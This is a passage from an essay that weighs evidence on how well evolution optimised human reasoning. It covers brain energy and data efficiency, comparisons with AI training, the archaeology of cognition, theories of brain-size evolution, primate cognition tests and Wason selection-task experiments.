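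Cannell conceded that the phrase should have been "limits for conventional computation" but maintained the rest of the claim. Getting below those limits would take reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, and hardly anyone is trying to build them. The physicist David Wolpert partly supported this in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), saying that physicists in the field see reversible computing as a non-starter. Wolpert also presumed that the brain must be highly optimised for energy efficiency because it uses so much energy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), another physicist, Jess Riedel, thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the Landauer limit. As an example of waste in biology, Riedel cited a chemical signal that uses billions of molecules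 to send about five bits.

These views can be reconciled. The brain's energy use can be half a million times the physical minimum and still be close to the best that anyone could achieve with cells. But that weakens the argument Yudkowsky based on the number. Neurons have existed for hundreds of millions of years and use a lot of energy, so selection has had both the time and the reason to make them efficient. If a huge gap remains, it comes from the materials, so we can't use it to judge how badly evolution did with reasoning, which depends on how well those same materials are organised.

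### Bigger machines

A reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* questions whether it matters if Cannell is right that no practical computer will ever be more energy-efficient than the brain, since a builder could make "a brain the size of a factory". Others in the discussion compared birds with jets. A bird may use less energy per mile, but a jet is faster and carries passengers.

Electricity is cheap enough to run a machine that uses far more power than the brain. A machine that needed a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. By Cannell's own figures, power use rises in proportion to the rate of signalling, so a brain-like machine running a million times faster than a brain would need about 10 megawatts, roughly what several thousand homes use. It would get hotter than the surface of the sun if it were the size of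 a skull, but it could be built larger.

Cannell accepts that machines can far surpass people. He used the efficiency argument to dispute Yudkowsky's narrower claim that an AI might improve itself by many factors of ten within days on the hardware it already had. The time it takes to manufacture more chips matters a good deal for that claim, but very little for whether AI could eventually out-reason people.

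### Data

The brain looks strongest in data efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day will have met about 330 million by the age of 30. Even at 100,000 a day, the total is 1.1 billion. Cannell gets a higher figure, about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), by assuming that people think at ten tokens a second without a break. Cannell also suggested that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as much, or 10 trillion tokens. That is about 7.5 trillion words, nearly 7,000 times the 1.1 billion total and over 20,000 times the 330 million total.

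People learn from more than words. Cannell estimates that the senses deliver about a million bits a second, or 10^15 bits by age 30. Ten trillion tokens of plain text, at about 32 bits each, come to 3 × 10^14 bits, so the person has received more data than the model. Hardly any of that sensory data is about abstract subjects such as algebra, though, so for those subjects it is fairer to compare word counts.

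Erdil thinks the brain has better learning methods mainly for skills that evolved long ago, such as seeing and moving. But people also seem to learn mathematics from remarkably little text. A student who reads twenty 400-word pages of it a day for ten years reads about 29 million words. If only 1% of GPT-4's training text was mathematical, the model was trained on over 2,500 times as much, yet it could not do mathematics at the level of a researcher.

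People's advantage in learning from limited data appears to extend to abstract reasoning, which weakens the claim that they are badly equipped for it. But students may be borrowing a general learning method that evolution refined for other purposes, as supporters of universal learning would expect. Students also do far more than read. They work through exercises and think about a hard page for days, and Erdil suggests that the brain may owe much of its advantage to making its own practice material and choosing where to direct effort. Developers, meanwhile, have had reasons to use data inefficiently. Cannell notes that the same amount of computation could train a brain-sized network on one lifetime of data or a network a hundred times smaller on far more. While text was plentiful, there was little pressure to use less of it.

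A system can also learn inefficiently and still end up better than people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, surpassed people at Go after playing far more games than anyone could in a lifetime. Cannell thinks it learned no more per game than a brain would. Its advantage was the number of games, and it could generate as many as it needed because a program can score each one. The same is true of any task whose results can be checked. Nobody can generate a million examples of wars or corporate mergers with reliable results, and Erdil expected the shortage of data to be particularly severe in high-level management. Within abstract reasoning, poor data efficiency is therefore most likely to limit machines in open-ended tasks like these.

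### Forecasting from the brain

Several people have tried to predict when AI would match human abilities by estimating when computers would match the brain's computation. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) called this a trick that never works. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expected human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy differently. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently. How much computation a machine needs depends on what its builders know, which keeps changing.

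The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that it predicted spending and chip prices well but algorithmic progress badly. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make each operation about 30% more useful every year, but the actual improvement was about 200%. With updated figures, a later version of the model gives 2030. Yudkowsky was right that knowledge would matter more than the forecast allowed, but the entirely new approach he thought might upset such calculations had not appeared. Counting the brain's operations gave a reasonable estimate of the scale of the problem, to within a few factors of ten.

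Counting operations is a poor way to compare two reasoners. If methods improve threefold a year, a result that takes 10^25 operations one year needs about 240 times fewer five years later on the same kind of chip. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model without being markedly better than smaller rivals. Some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 used less than about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's computation. The physical figures are strong evidence that a machine can have more speed, power and practice than any brain. But they don't show how much better a brain might have reasoned with the 10^25 operations it already gets, which is the part of the argument that depends on evolution.

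## Evidence on how old human reasoning is and what it was selected for

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered the theory independently of Charles Darwin, came to believe that natural selection could not explain the human mind, because early people had no use for mathematics. Moravec used a similar observation to argue that selection had never refined human reasoning. Both arguments depend on when people began to reason abstractly and whether reasoning well in this way helped them survive.

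### Wallace's puzzle

Natural selection improves an organ only as far as the improvement helps its owner survive and reproduce. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace argued that the human brain was an exception. By his figures, the people whom Victorians called savages had brains at least five-sixths as large as Europeans', whereas apes' brains were about a third of human size. Yet he thought hunting and gathering took little more intelligence than an ape has. The brain therefore seemed to him "prepared in advance" for civilisation, and he inferred that a higher intelligence had prepared it.

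Nineteen years later, Wallace extended the argument to mathematics in *Darwinism Applied to Man*. He argued that the Greeks' few mathematicians did not help them defeat the Persians, and that Rome's skill at laying out roads and camps did not save it from barbarians who had almost no mathematics. If mathematical ability had never determined who survived, selection could not have produced it.

Darwin looked for the beginnings of human faculties in animals, which show memory, curiosity and some reasoning. Wallace accepted that the mind had developed gradually, but replied that a gradual change can still have a new cause, just as glaciers reshaped valleys that rivers had begun. In *On the Development of the Intellectual and Moral Faculties*, a chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin proposed how selection could act on intelligence. If a clever member of a tribe invented a better snare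 or weapon, the others would copy it, and the tribe would grow and displace its neighbours. Selection could favour ingenuity in this way long before anyone did mathematics.

Wallace also badly underestimated hunter-gatherers. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada made powerful bows without springy wood. They had only driftwood, horn and antler, which withstand squeezing better than stretching, so they lashed a web of sinew to the side of the bow that stretches. Wallace took a lack of number words as a sign that a people had little mathematical ability, but children from such societies can learn mathematics at school.

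In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects Wallace's supernatural answer to the puzzle and offers two of his own. Plants and animals have defences, such as poisons and speed, that change only over many generations. People can work out a trap or a weapon to overcome them within one lifetime, so reasoning about cause and effect would have helped them get food. Pinker also suggests that people think about abstract subjects by metaphor, reusing faculties that evolved for physical problems and social life.

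If Pinker is right, premise 2 is partly wrong, because selection favoured reasoning long before mathematics existed. But it favoured reasoning about prey, tools and rivals, where a few good steps and a rough answer are usually enough. People did not need long proofs to survive, so human reasoning should have the most room for improvement where deductions are long and a single mistake makes the result wrong, as in Shanks's calculation of pi.

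*The evolution of language by sexual selection* gives a different answer to a modern version of the puzzle, which is why human intelligence seems to far exceed what life on the savannah required. It proposes that people chose clever mates. Selection for intelligence could then have been strong, although it would have favored impressing a partner more than being right.

### Is abstract reasoning less than 100,000 years old?

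Moravec's date now looks too recent for the abilities behind abstract thought. Archaeologists infer reasoning from objects that would be hard to make without it.

| Find | Approximate age in years |
|---|---|
| Stone tools with unusually long manufacturing sequences | from about 600,000 |
| Stone points that may have tipped spears, Kathu Pan, South Africa | 500,000 |
| Zigzag lines on a shell, probably cut by *Homo erectus*, Java | 430,000 to 540,000 |
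| Two logs joined by a cut notch, Kalambo Falls, Zambia | at least 476,000 |
| Ochre engraved with patterns of lines, Blombos Cave, South Africa | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Glue mixed from plant gum and ochre, Sibudu Cave, South Africa | 70,000 |
| Written mathematics, Mesopotamia | 4,000 to 5,000 |

The tool sequences come from a 2024 study by Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault, who compared the steps needed to make stone tools from across 3.3 million years. They concluded that by about 600,000 years ago toolmakers were building on techniques passed down from earlier generations. The archaeologist Lyn Wadley used the glue to make a more direct argument about reasoning. She argued that natural gum and ochre vary, so no fixed recipe works, and the maker has to keep adjusting the mixture and the fire while thinking ahead to the finished tool.

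None of these finds proves that anyone reasoned abstractly. A zigzag might be idle scratching, and critics doubt that the Kathu Pan points were spear tips. The date when human populations separated is perhaps better evidence. The ancestors of today's San people in southern Africa began to separate from the ancestors of other living people at least 135,000 years ago. Because every living population has language, Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued in 2025 that the capacity for it must be at least that old. The same reasoning applies to the capacity to learn mathematics. Brains had also approached their present size long before then. Early Neanderthals from about 400,000 years ago had brains averaging 1,241 cubic centimetres, not far below today's average (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*).

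Moravec's figure is thus too low for the age of the human capacity to reason and far too high for the age of formal mathematics. His contrast with perception still holds, because even 600,000 years is short compared with the more than 500 million years that animals have had eyes.

But selection may have needed only a short time to improve reasoning substantially. At 25 years to a generation, 100,000 years is 4,000 generations. Erdil notes that even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory, but 4,000 generations is several times longer than that. If selection had raised average reasoning ability by only a thousandth of a standard deviation per generation, the total gain would have been four standard deviations, enough to put the average person above nearly everyone in the starting population. Premise 2 therefore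 depends less on how old human reasoning is than on whether better reasoners had more surviving children.

### What made the brain grow

Brain size in the human line has tripled over four million years (González-Forero, 2024, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*). Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so researchers have looked for the benefit that outweighed the extra energy use.

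The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis proposes that primates evolved large brains to cope with social life. In 1992 Dunbar compared primate species by the size of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, relative to the rest of the brain. Species that lived in larger groups had relatively larger neocortices, but the share of fruit in their diet was unrelated to neocortex size. If the hypothesis is right, selection acted more strongly on the ability to keep track of allies and rivals than on logic.

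DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) repeated the comparison in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, using more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?* After allowing for body size and how closely the species were related, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but group size and mating system no longer predicted brain size. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more intelligence. It also supplies more energy to run a brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, a first-person account of the research, DeCasien is more cautious about people, suggesting that technological innovation may have come first and that social life then made use of the same parts of the brain.

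Later studies still give social life a role in the evolution of large brains, but a smaller one than Dunbar did. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found consistent links between diet and brain size in primates, and some evidence of a link with sociality. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* (2024) used the distance a species travels each day as a measure of how hard it has to work for food. This distance predicted the size of the whole brain and of two regions at the front that help with planning and control. Population density, the social measure, mattered as much as distance for one of those regions, but much less for the whole brain.

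All of these are correlations between species. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that a brain that grew for some other reason might then have allowed its owners to live in larger groups. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to avoid this problem in 2018 by simulating the growth of the brain. In their model, each female divides her energy between brain, body and reproduction. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, and skills bring in more energy by solving four kinds of challenge:

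- finding food alone
- finding food with a partner
- competing with another individual
- competing as a pair against another pair

González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of challenges that would produce human brain and body sizes. The best match was 60% finding food on one's own, 30% cooperating and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals started an arms race, but the resulting brains needed too much energy to last.

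The percentages are settings that made the model fit, not measurements of how anyone lived, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data that could check them directly. The model has 26 adjustable quantities and produces some unrealistic histories for earlier species, with the brain of *Homo habilis* swinging between 400 grams and almost a kilogram. Human-sized brains appear in the model only if someone who is already skilled keeps benefiting from learning, which might happen when there is a store of culture to learn from.

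In the 2024 version of the model, brain size grows as a by-product, because the genes that enlarge the brain also increase fertility later in life. This result gives premise 2 little support, because the model rules out direct selection on the brain by assuming that only fertility affects reproductive success. The brain must still bring in energy to make up for what it uses. The model also treats skill as a single quantity, so it cannot show whether selection favoured logic, tracking or memory for fruit trees.

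John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, doubted that there is any such single quantity. Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology and a leading supporter of evolved modularity, argued that a program that makes an animal clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. Brains became more capable by adding specialised programs. Selection kept those that led to more descendants, and none of them had to solve problems in general. This supports Moravec's view that nobody should expect a purpose-built faculty for science. Tooby also thought that evolution had explored only a tiny fraction of possible programs, leaving room for machines to think in very different ways.

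### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Over the past 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, farming, cities and writing created new uses for calculation and planning. Ancient DNA lets researchers check whether people evolved in response. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of 8,433 people who had lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 living people. They looked for gene variants that became steadily more or less common in ways that migration and chance could not explain, and found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. The variants that became more common included many that are associated today with higher intelligence-test scores, more schooling and higher household income.

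This is evidence against the idea that selection had no time to act on recent abilities, but it is far from showing selection for abstract reasoning. Bronze Age farmers had no schooling or household income in the modern sense, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear what the variants did for people in the past. The same variants may affect health or temperament. Researchers estimate their effects in modern populations, where ancestry and upbringing are hard to separate. The sample also covers only one part of the world.

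Selection can also change direction. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues found that genetic variants linked to more schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people who carried them had fewer children.

### Does wide variation mean weak selection?

Erdil proposes that, without a record of who had children, past selection could be inferred from how much people differ now. Wallace used almost the same test in 1889. He estimated that abilities that mattered to survival, such as running and eyesight, varied by only about a fifth around the average, while a first-class mathematician was a hundred or even a thousand times better at mathematics than an ordinary person. Wallace concluded that selection had not produced mathematical ability. Erdil draws the weaker conclusion that selection has not refined it much, and treats the size of the gap as one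 signal among many.

The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. Wallace noted that the best mathematics students at Cambridge often earned thirty times as many marks as those at the bottom of the honours list. A hard exam can produce that ratio from a modest difference in ability. Similarly, a champion high jumper will clear a two-metre bar many times and most people never will, though the champion jumps perhaps twice as high. Jumping is an old ability, and those scores would not show that there had been little selection for it. Tenfold differences in research productivity may arise in the same way.

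Biologists have also found that traits under strong selection can vary a great deal. In 1992 the geneticist David Houle reviewed measurements from many species and found that traits closely tied to reproductive success, such as the number of offspring, had more genetic variation relative to their average than body measurements did. Earlier researchers had thought that selection uses up the genetic variation in such traits, because their heritability (the share of the variation that is due to genes) is low.

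A trait can have lower heritability than another but more genetic variation relative to its average. In a hypothetical species, length averages 100 millimetres, and genes and environment each contribute a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. The heritability of length is 16 / (16 + 16), or 50%, and its genetic standard deviation is 4% of the average. The number of offspring averages 10, with a genetic standard deviation of 1 and an environmental one of 3. Its heritability is only 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, but its genetic standard deviation is 10% of the average.

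One reason is mutation–selection balance. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and selection takes time to remove them. A simple version of the mathematics runs as follows:

1. Each person is born with an average of U new mutations that lower an ability, and each mutation lowers it by an amount a.
2. Losing one unit of the ability reduces the expected number of children by a fraction b, so one mutation reduces it by ab.
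3. Selection takes about 1/(ab) generations to remove a mutation, so at any time people carry an average of U/(ab) of them.
4. If mutations occur independently, the variance in the number that people carry equals the average, U/(ab). Each one shifts the ability by a, so the variance in the ability is a² × U/(ab), which is aU/b.

Erdil's test relies on b, the strength of selection. Halving b doubles the variance, as he would expect, but so does doubling U, which depends on how many genes an ability involves. Most human genes are active in the brain, so mutations can harm reasoning in many ways. If reasoning depends on ten times as many genes as some simpler trait, its variance will be ten times as large under equally strong selection. The wide spread of mathematical talent is compatible with premise 2, but it would probably exist even if the premise were false.

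### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Comparing people with apes is another way to find out what selection changed. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two ideas. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes at every kind of problem. If people evolved special skills for learning from one another, children too young for school should do better than apes on social problems but not on physical ones.

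The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of 10, and 32 orangutans with an average age of 6. The apes lived in African sanctuaries and an Indonesian care centre. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, most of which involved finding or reaching a hidden reward.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
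| **Physical tasks, average** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| Following a reward moved out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Following it when the containers rotate | 55% | 56% | 46% |
| Following it when the containers swap places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Choosing the larger quantity | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| Choosing after more is added | 64% | 69% | 61% |
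| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Finding it from how it changes the look of its cover | 83% | 68% | 64% |
| Using a stick to reach it | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| **Social tasks, average** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding cues to a hiding place | 84% | 63% | 65% |
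| Pointing to a hiding place | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Gesturing where the other person can see | 59% | 34% | 26% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Herrmann and colleagues found that children did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks and much better on the social ones. They concluded that children have a special ability to learn from others, which later lets them acquire everything else, including mathematics.

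The social average depends heavily on one task, copying a solution, which had only three trials. The average weights three groups of tasks equally, and copying is a group by itself. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on this average falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

The children also did better at three of the four tasks about causes, and worse only at the one that required handling a stick. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That ability would be much closer to science than a talent for copying. But they suggest it may have evolved for understanding other people and only later been applied to physical causes.

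Leavens, Bard and Hopkins argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017) that the comparison between children and apes cannot reveal what evolved. The children had grown up with people who pointed at things and handed them objects, and came to the laboratory with a parent. The apes had grown up in institutions and took the tests in enclosures. The groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them. In an earlier experiment on pointing, children outperformed a group of apes, but the two apes in that group raised in a human environment did about as well as the children.

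Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys scored much like the apes, though their brains are far smaller. The physical tasks may therefore measure old skills that most primates share. If so, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence about the reasoning that adults use in science.

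Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that people differ from other animals in being able to compare relations. On their account, other animals can learn that two things look alike, but only people can see that a pair of identical squares is like a pair of identical circles because the items in each pair match. Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell large arrays of identical pictures from large arrays of different ones, but they do worse as the number of pictures falls, which suggests that they respond to how varied the array looks. Algebra and scientific analogy are based on seeing the same relation in different materials. If this ability is uniquely human, it is at most about six million years old, the time since people and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. The claim that only people have it may be too strong, since Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015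 that two crows matched pairs by their relations without any training on that task.

### From chimpanzees to science

Yudkowsky sees the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence can improve quickly. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, a short time in evolution, and the most obvious change to the human brain since then is that it roughly tripled in size. Yet people have reached the Moon, while chimpanzees have not come close to farming. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that such modest changes could not have increased ability so much if improvements to a brain brought steeply diminishing returns. A few improvements to an AI system might therefore also make it much more capable.

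Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that chimpanzees are bad at science because selection never favoured being good at it. Slightly more talent for technology was of little use to chimpanzees, so the talent could stay near zero while their brains improved in other ways. Once human ancestors began to benefit from technology, progress was fast because many easy improvements were still available. AI developers try to make every system useful, so Christiano expected their progress to be more gradual. The two disagree about how suddenly AI will improve, but Christiano's reply supports premise 2, and neither view suggests that people are near the limit of what is possible.

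Henrich, Boyd and Richerson attribute much of the gap to culture instead. Their best-known example is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845 with a large library, a carefully chosen crew and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and everyone died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. The sailors were as intelligent as the Netsilik, but in two years they could not work out how to live as the Netsilik did. When Roald Amundsen wintered on the island in 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him, and his crew survived.

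Even people who know that a solution exists may be unable to reinvent it. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of Greenland, and the survivors lost the skill of making kayaks and bows. They remembered these tools and badly needed them, but went without for about forty years, until visitors from Baffin Island taught them the skill again.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that no individual is clever enough to invent what even the simplest foraging society knows, and that people often use a technique without understanding why it works. This suggests that selection may have favored copying a good method more than deriving one. *The origins of human cumulative culture* similarly treats advanced human thinking as a result of selection for passing knowledge on. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes the genetic changes as small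 adjustments to tolerance, attention, self-control and working memory, and attributes the rest of the development to the environments that people build for learners.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich's work, goes further, describing the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees as "small to none". That is hard to believe, because people have raised chimpanzees in their homes, surrounded by human culture, and none has learned to read or do algebra. Culture explains how people came to know so much, but they also needed brains capable of absorbing it.

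The cultural account supports premise 3 for single brains, since it implies that individuals are poor at working things out from scratch. Nick Bostrom wrote more generally in 2014 that people are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that they did so because they got there first. But *Limits to Learning* argues that machines face the same constraint, because they need new data from trial and error to go beyond what they can absorb from human culture.

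## Experiments on how well people reason

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a card puzzle that researchers have since studied more than any other reasoning problem. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an E on one side, it has a 4 on the other. The task is to name only the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

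The right answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or just E. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) reports that only about 10% of people get it right. The E card breaks the rule if it has anything but a 4 on the back, and the 7 card breaks it if it has an E on the back. The K card doesn't matter because the rule is only about cards with an E, and the 4 card doesn't matter because the rule doesn't say that every 4 has an E behind it.

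The puzzle takes two short deductions and no special knowledge, and any program that applies the rules of logic can solve it. People do much better when the rule is about something else, so the 10% success rate may be weaker evidence than it looks for premise 3, that people reason far below what is possible.

### Catching cheats

In a version from 1982, the participant plays a police officer enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stand for four people and show "beer", "Coke", "22 years" and "16 years". Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. These correspond to E and 7 in the abstract puzzle, although the question is slightly different because the officer looks for people breaking a given rule, whereas Wason asked whether the rule was true.

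Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, gave an evolutionary explanation. People gain from trading favours only if they notice those who accept a favour without returning it, so natural selection should have produced a mental module for detecting cheats.

Familiarity with drinking ages might have explained the result, so Cosmides invented a culture in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. In one story, cassava was a rationed benefit that men had to earn, and an untattooed man who ate it was cheating. In another, tattooed men lived in a different place and ate what was available there. Of 24 Harvard students, 75% chose the right cards for the story about rationing. A second experiment used private bargains instead of laws, and only 25% solved the version without an exchange. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) found the same advantage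 for social exchange in the first of its four experiments, which together had 760 participants.

Cosmides also reversed the rule, so that it became "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." The logically correct answer was now to check the men with tattoos and the men who were not eating cassava. Most students instead checked the men without tattoos and the men eating cassava, which is how to find cheats. Cosmides concluded that the students had never been applying logic, and that looking for cheats had happened to give the logical answer in the original version.

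### The rival explanation

Sperber and colleagues think that most people choose cards without consciously reasoning about them. They understand the rule as they would any remark, and pick the cards that bear on whatever it first brings to mind. "If there is an E, there is a 4" makes people think of cards with both, so they check E and 4. A rule about drinking ages makes them think of an under-age drinker, so they check the beer and the 16-year-old.

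If this is right, a suitable story should make any rule easy. One of their experiments used a story about a machine that printed numbers on the front of cards and letters on the back. It had been printing the wrong letter behind some of the 6s. The man in charge repaired it and said that if a card had a 6 on the front, it had an E on the back. More than half the participants then chose the right cards, although nobody was cheating and the rule was again about letters and numbers.

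People also do well on abstract cards when the rule is negative. About 60% choose correctly when the rule is that a card with an E does not have a 4. Sperber and colleagues say that the negative wording draws attention to the forbidden combination. A simpler explanation is matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. Here those cards, E and 4, are also the correct ones.

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that relevance theory alone could not explain several results that Cosmides's approach had predicted, including good performance on rules about avoiding danger. Sperber and Girotto, in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, objected that looking for cheats makes the puzzle trivial, because anyone who knows that a cheat takes a benefit without meeting the condition for it can find the right cards without thinking about the rule. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues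 (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, gave the same people the same rule in different settings. The setting could lead people to either the usual mistake or the right answer, whether they were asked if the rule was true or if anyone was breaking it.

Experiments with the card task have not settled whether people have a special mechanism for catching cheats. But on both accounts, most of the successes come from something other than abstract reasoning, so they are not evidence that people are good at it. Sperber's account also makes the failures weaker evidence that people are bad at abstract reasoning, because someone who relies on an ordinary reading of the rule may be able to reason through the puzzle but never have tried.

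### When the wrong answer is reasonable

Sperber and colleagues calculate that people who check only the E card would judge the rule correctly 75% of the time, assuming that the E card and the 7 card each have a 50% chance of breaking it. They would be wrong only if the E card obeys the rule and the 7 card breaks it, which happens 25% of the time. Over 90% of people do choose the E card.

Choosing the 4 can also make sense. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, argue that people look for the evidence they expect to learn most from. A doctor who suspects that a seafood stall is making its customers ill would talk to the customers and to people who are ill. A healthy person who ate there could refute the suspicion, but telephoning every healthy person in town to find one would waste time. The people who are ill correspond to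 the 4 card, and healthy people to the 7.

This strategy works when exceptions matter only in proportion to how common they are. It is no use in mathematics, where a single exception, however rare, refutes a theorem.

Another of Wason's puzzles, from 1960, is closer to scientific research. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and the participant has to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many people guess that the numbers go up by two, and test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit, but the actual rule is any three rising numbers. To find out that their guess is too narrow, participants have to try a set that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 3. Only 6 of Wason's 29 students got the rule right the first time they announced one. The result is often cited as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

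### Did people evolve to reason in order to argue?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly for argument. Speakers need reasons to convince people who will not take their word for something, and listeners need to tell good reasons from bad ones. *Natural born arguers* explains that the theory treats argument as essentially cooperative, because people have to listen to each other and be ready to change their minds. A speaker who looks only for points in their own favour does little harm if others are there to object, but someone reasoning alone has the same bias and nobody to correct it.

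In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract card task to some students individually and to others in groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, but 70% of the groups did. Among groups whose members had first tried the task alone, 80% solved it.

The groups did better than their size alone can explain. If each student has a 9% chance of finding the answer, a group of five has a 38% chance of including someone who finds it (1 − 0.91⁵), and a group of six has a 43% chance. Even if that person always persuaded the others, the groups should have done much worse than they did. Discussion must have led some groups to an answer that none of their members would have found alone. But there were only 20 groups, and later studies found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one published in 2007 and from 20% to 63% in one published in 2016.

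A 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

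Working in groups does not fix every weakness in people's reasoning. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked 239 Argentinian students to judge, alone or in groups, whether arguments were logically valid. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better at spotting invalid arguments.

These experiments show that tests of people working alone underestimate what they can do. Most of the students who failed the card task could recognise the right answer once someone explained it. The experiments are weaker evidence about evolution, because discussion would help with any puzzle whose answer is hard to find but easy to explain, whatever reasoning evolved for. If Mercier and Sperber are right, natural selection acted on reasoning, as Pinker also argues, but it favoured producing and judging arguments among people who could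 reply.

### Memory and speed

Even when people reason in an ideal group, each person can keep only a small amount of information in mind while using it. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments on this capacity, called working memory, and concluded that people can hold only about four items when they can't rehearse or group them. An item can be large, however. Someone who knows the American agencies FBI and CIA can hold the letters FBICIA as two items instead of six.

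In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others. People did much worse with four variables than with three, and with five variables they did no better than guessing. Many problems in science have far more than five interacting variables, so people have to simplify them or work through them in pieces.

In 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people's deliberate behaviour is limited to about 10 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character conveys only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so memorising one takes in 65 bits. A champion who does this in 5.5 seconds before solving the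 cube blindfolded takes in about 12 bits a second. By contrast, they estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the estimate of 10 bits a second is far too low because it leaves out the information the brain needs to control the body. A typist's fingers, for example, have to make many fine adjustments that don't appear in the text.

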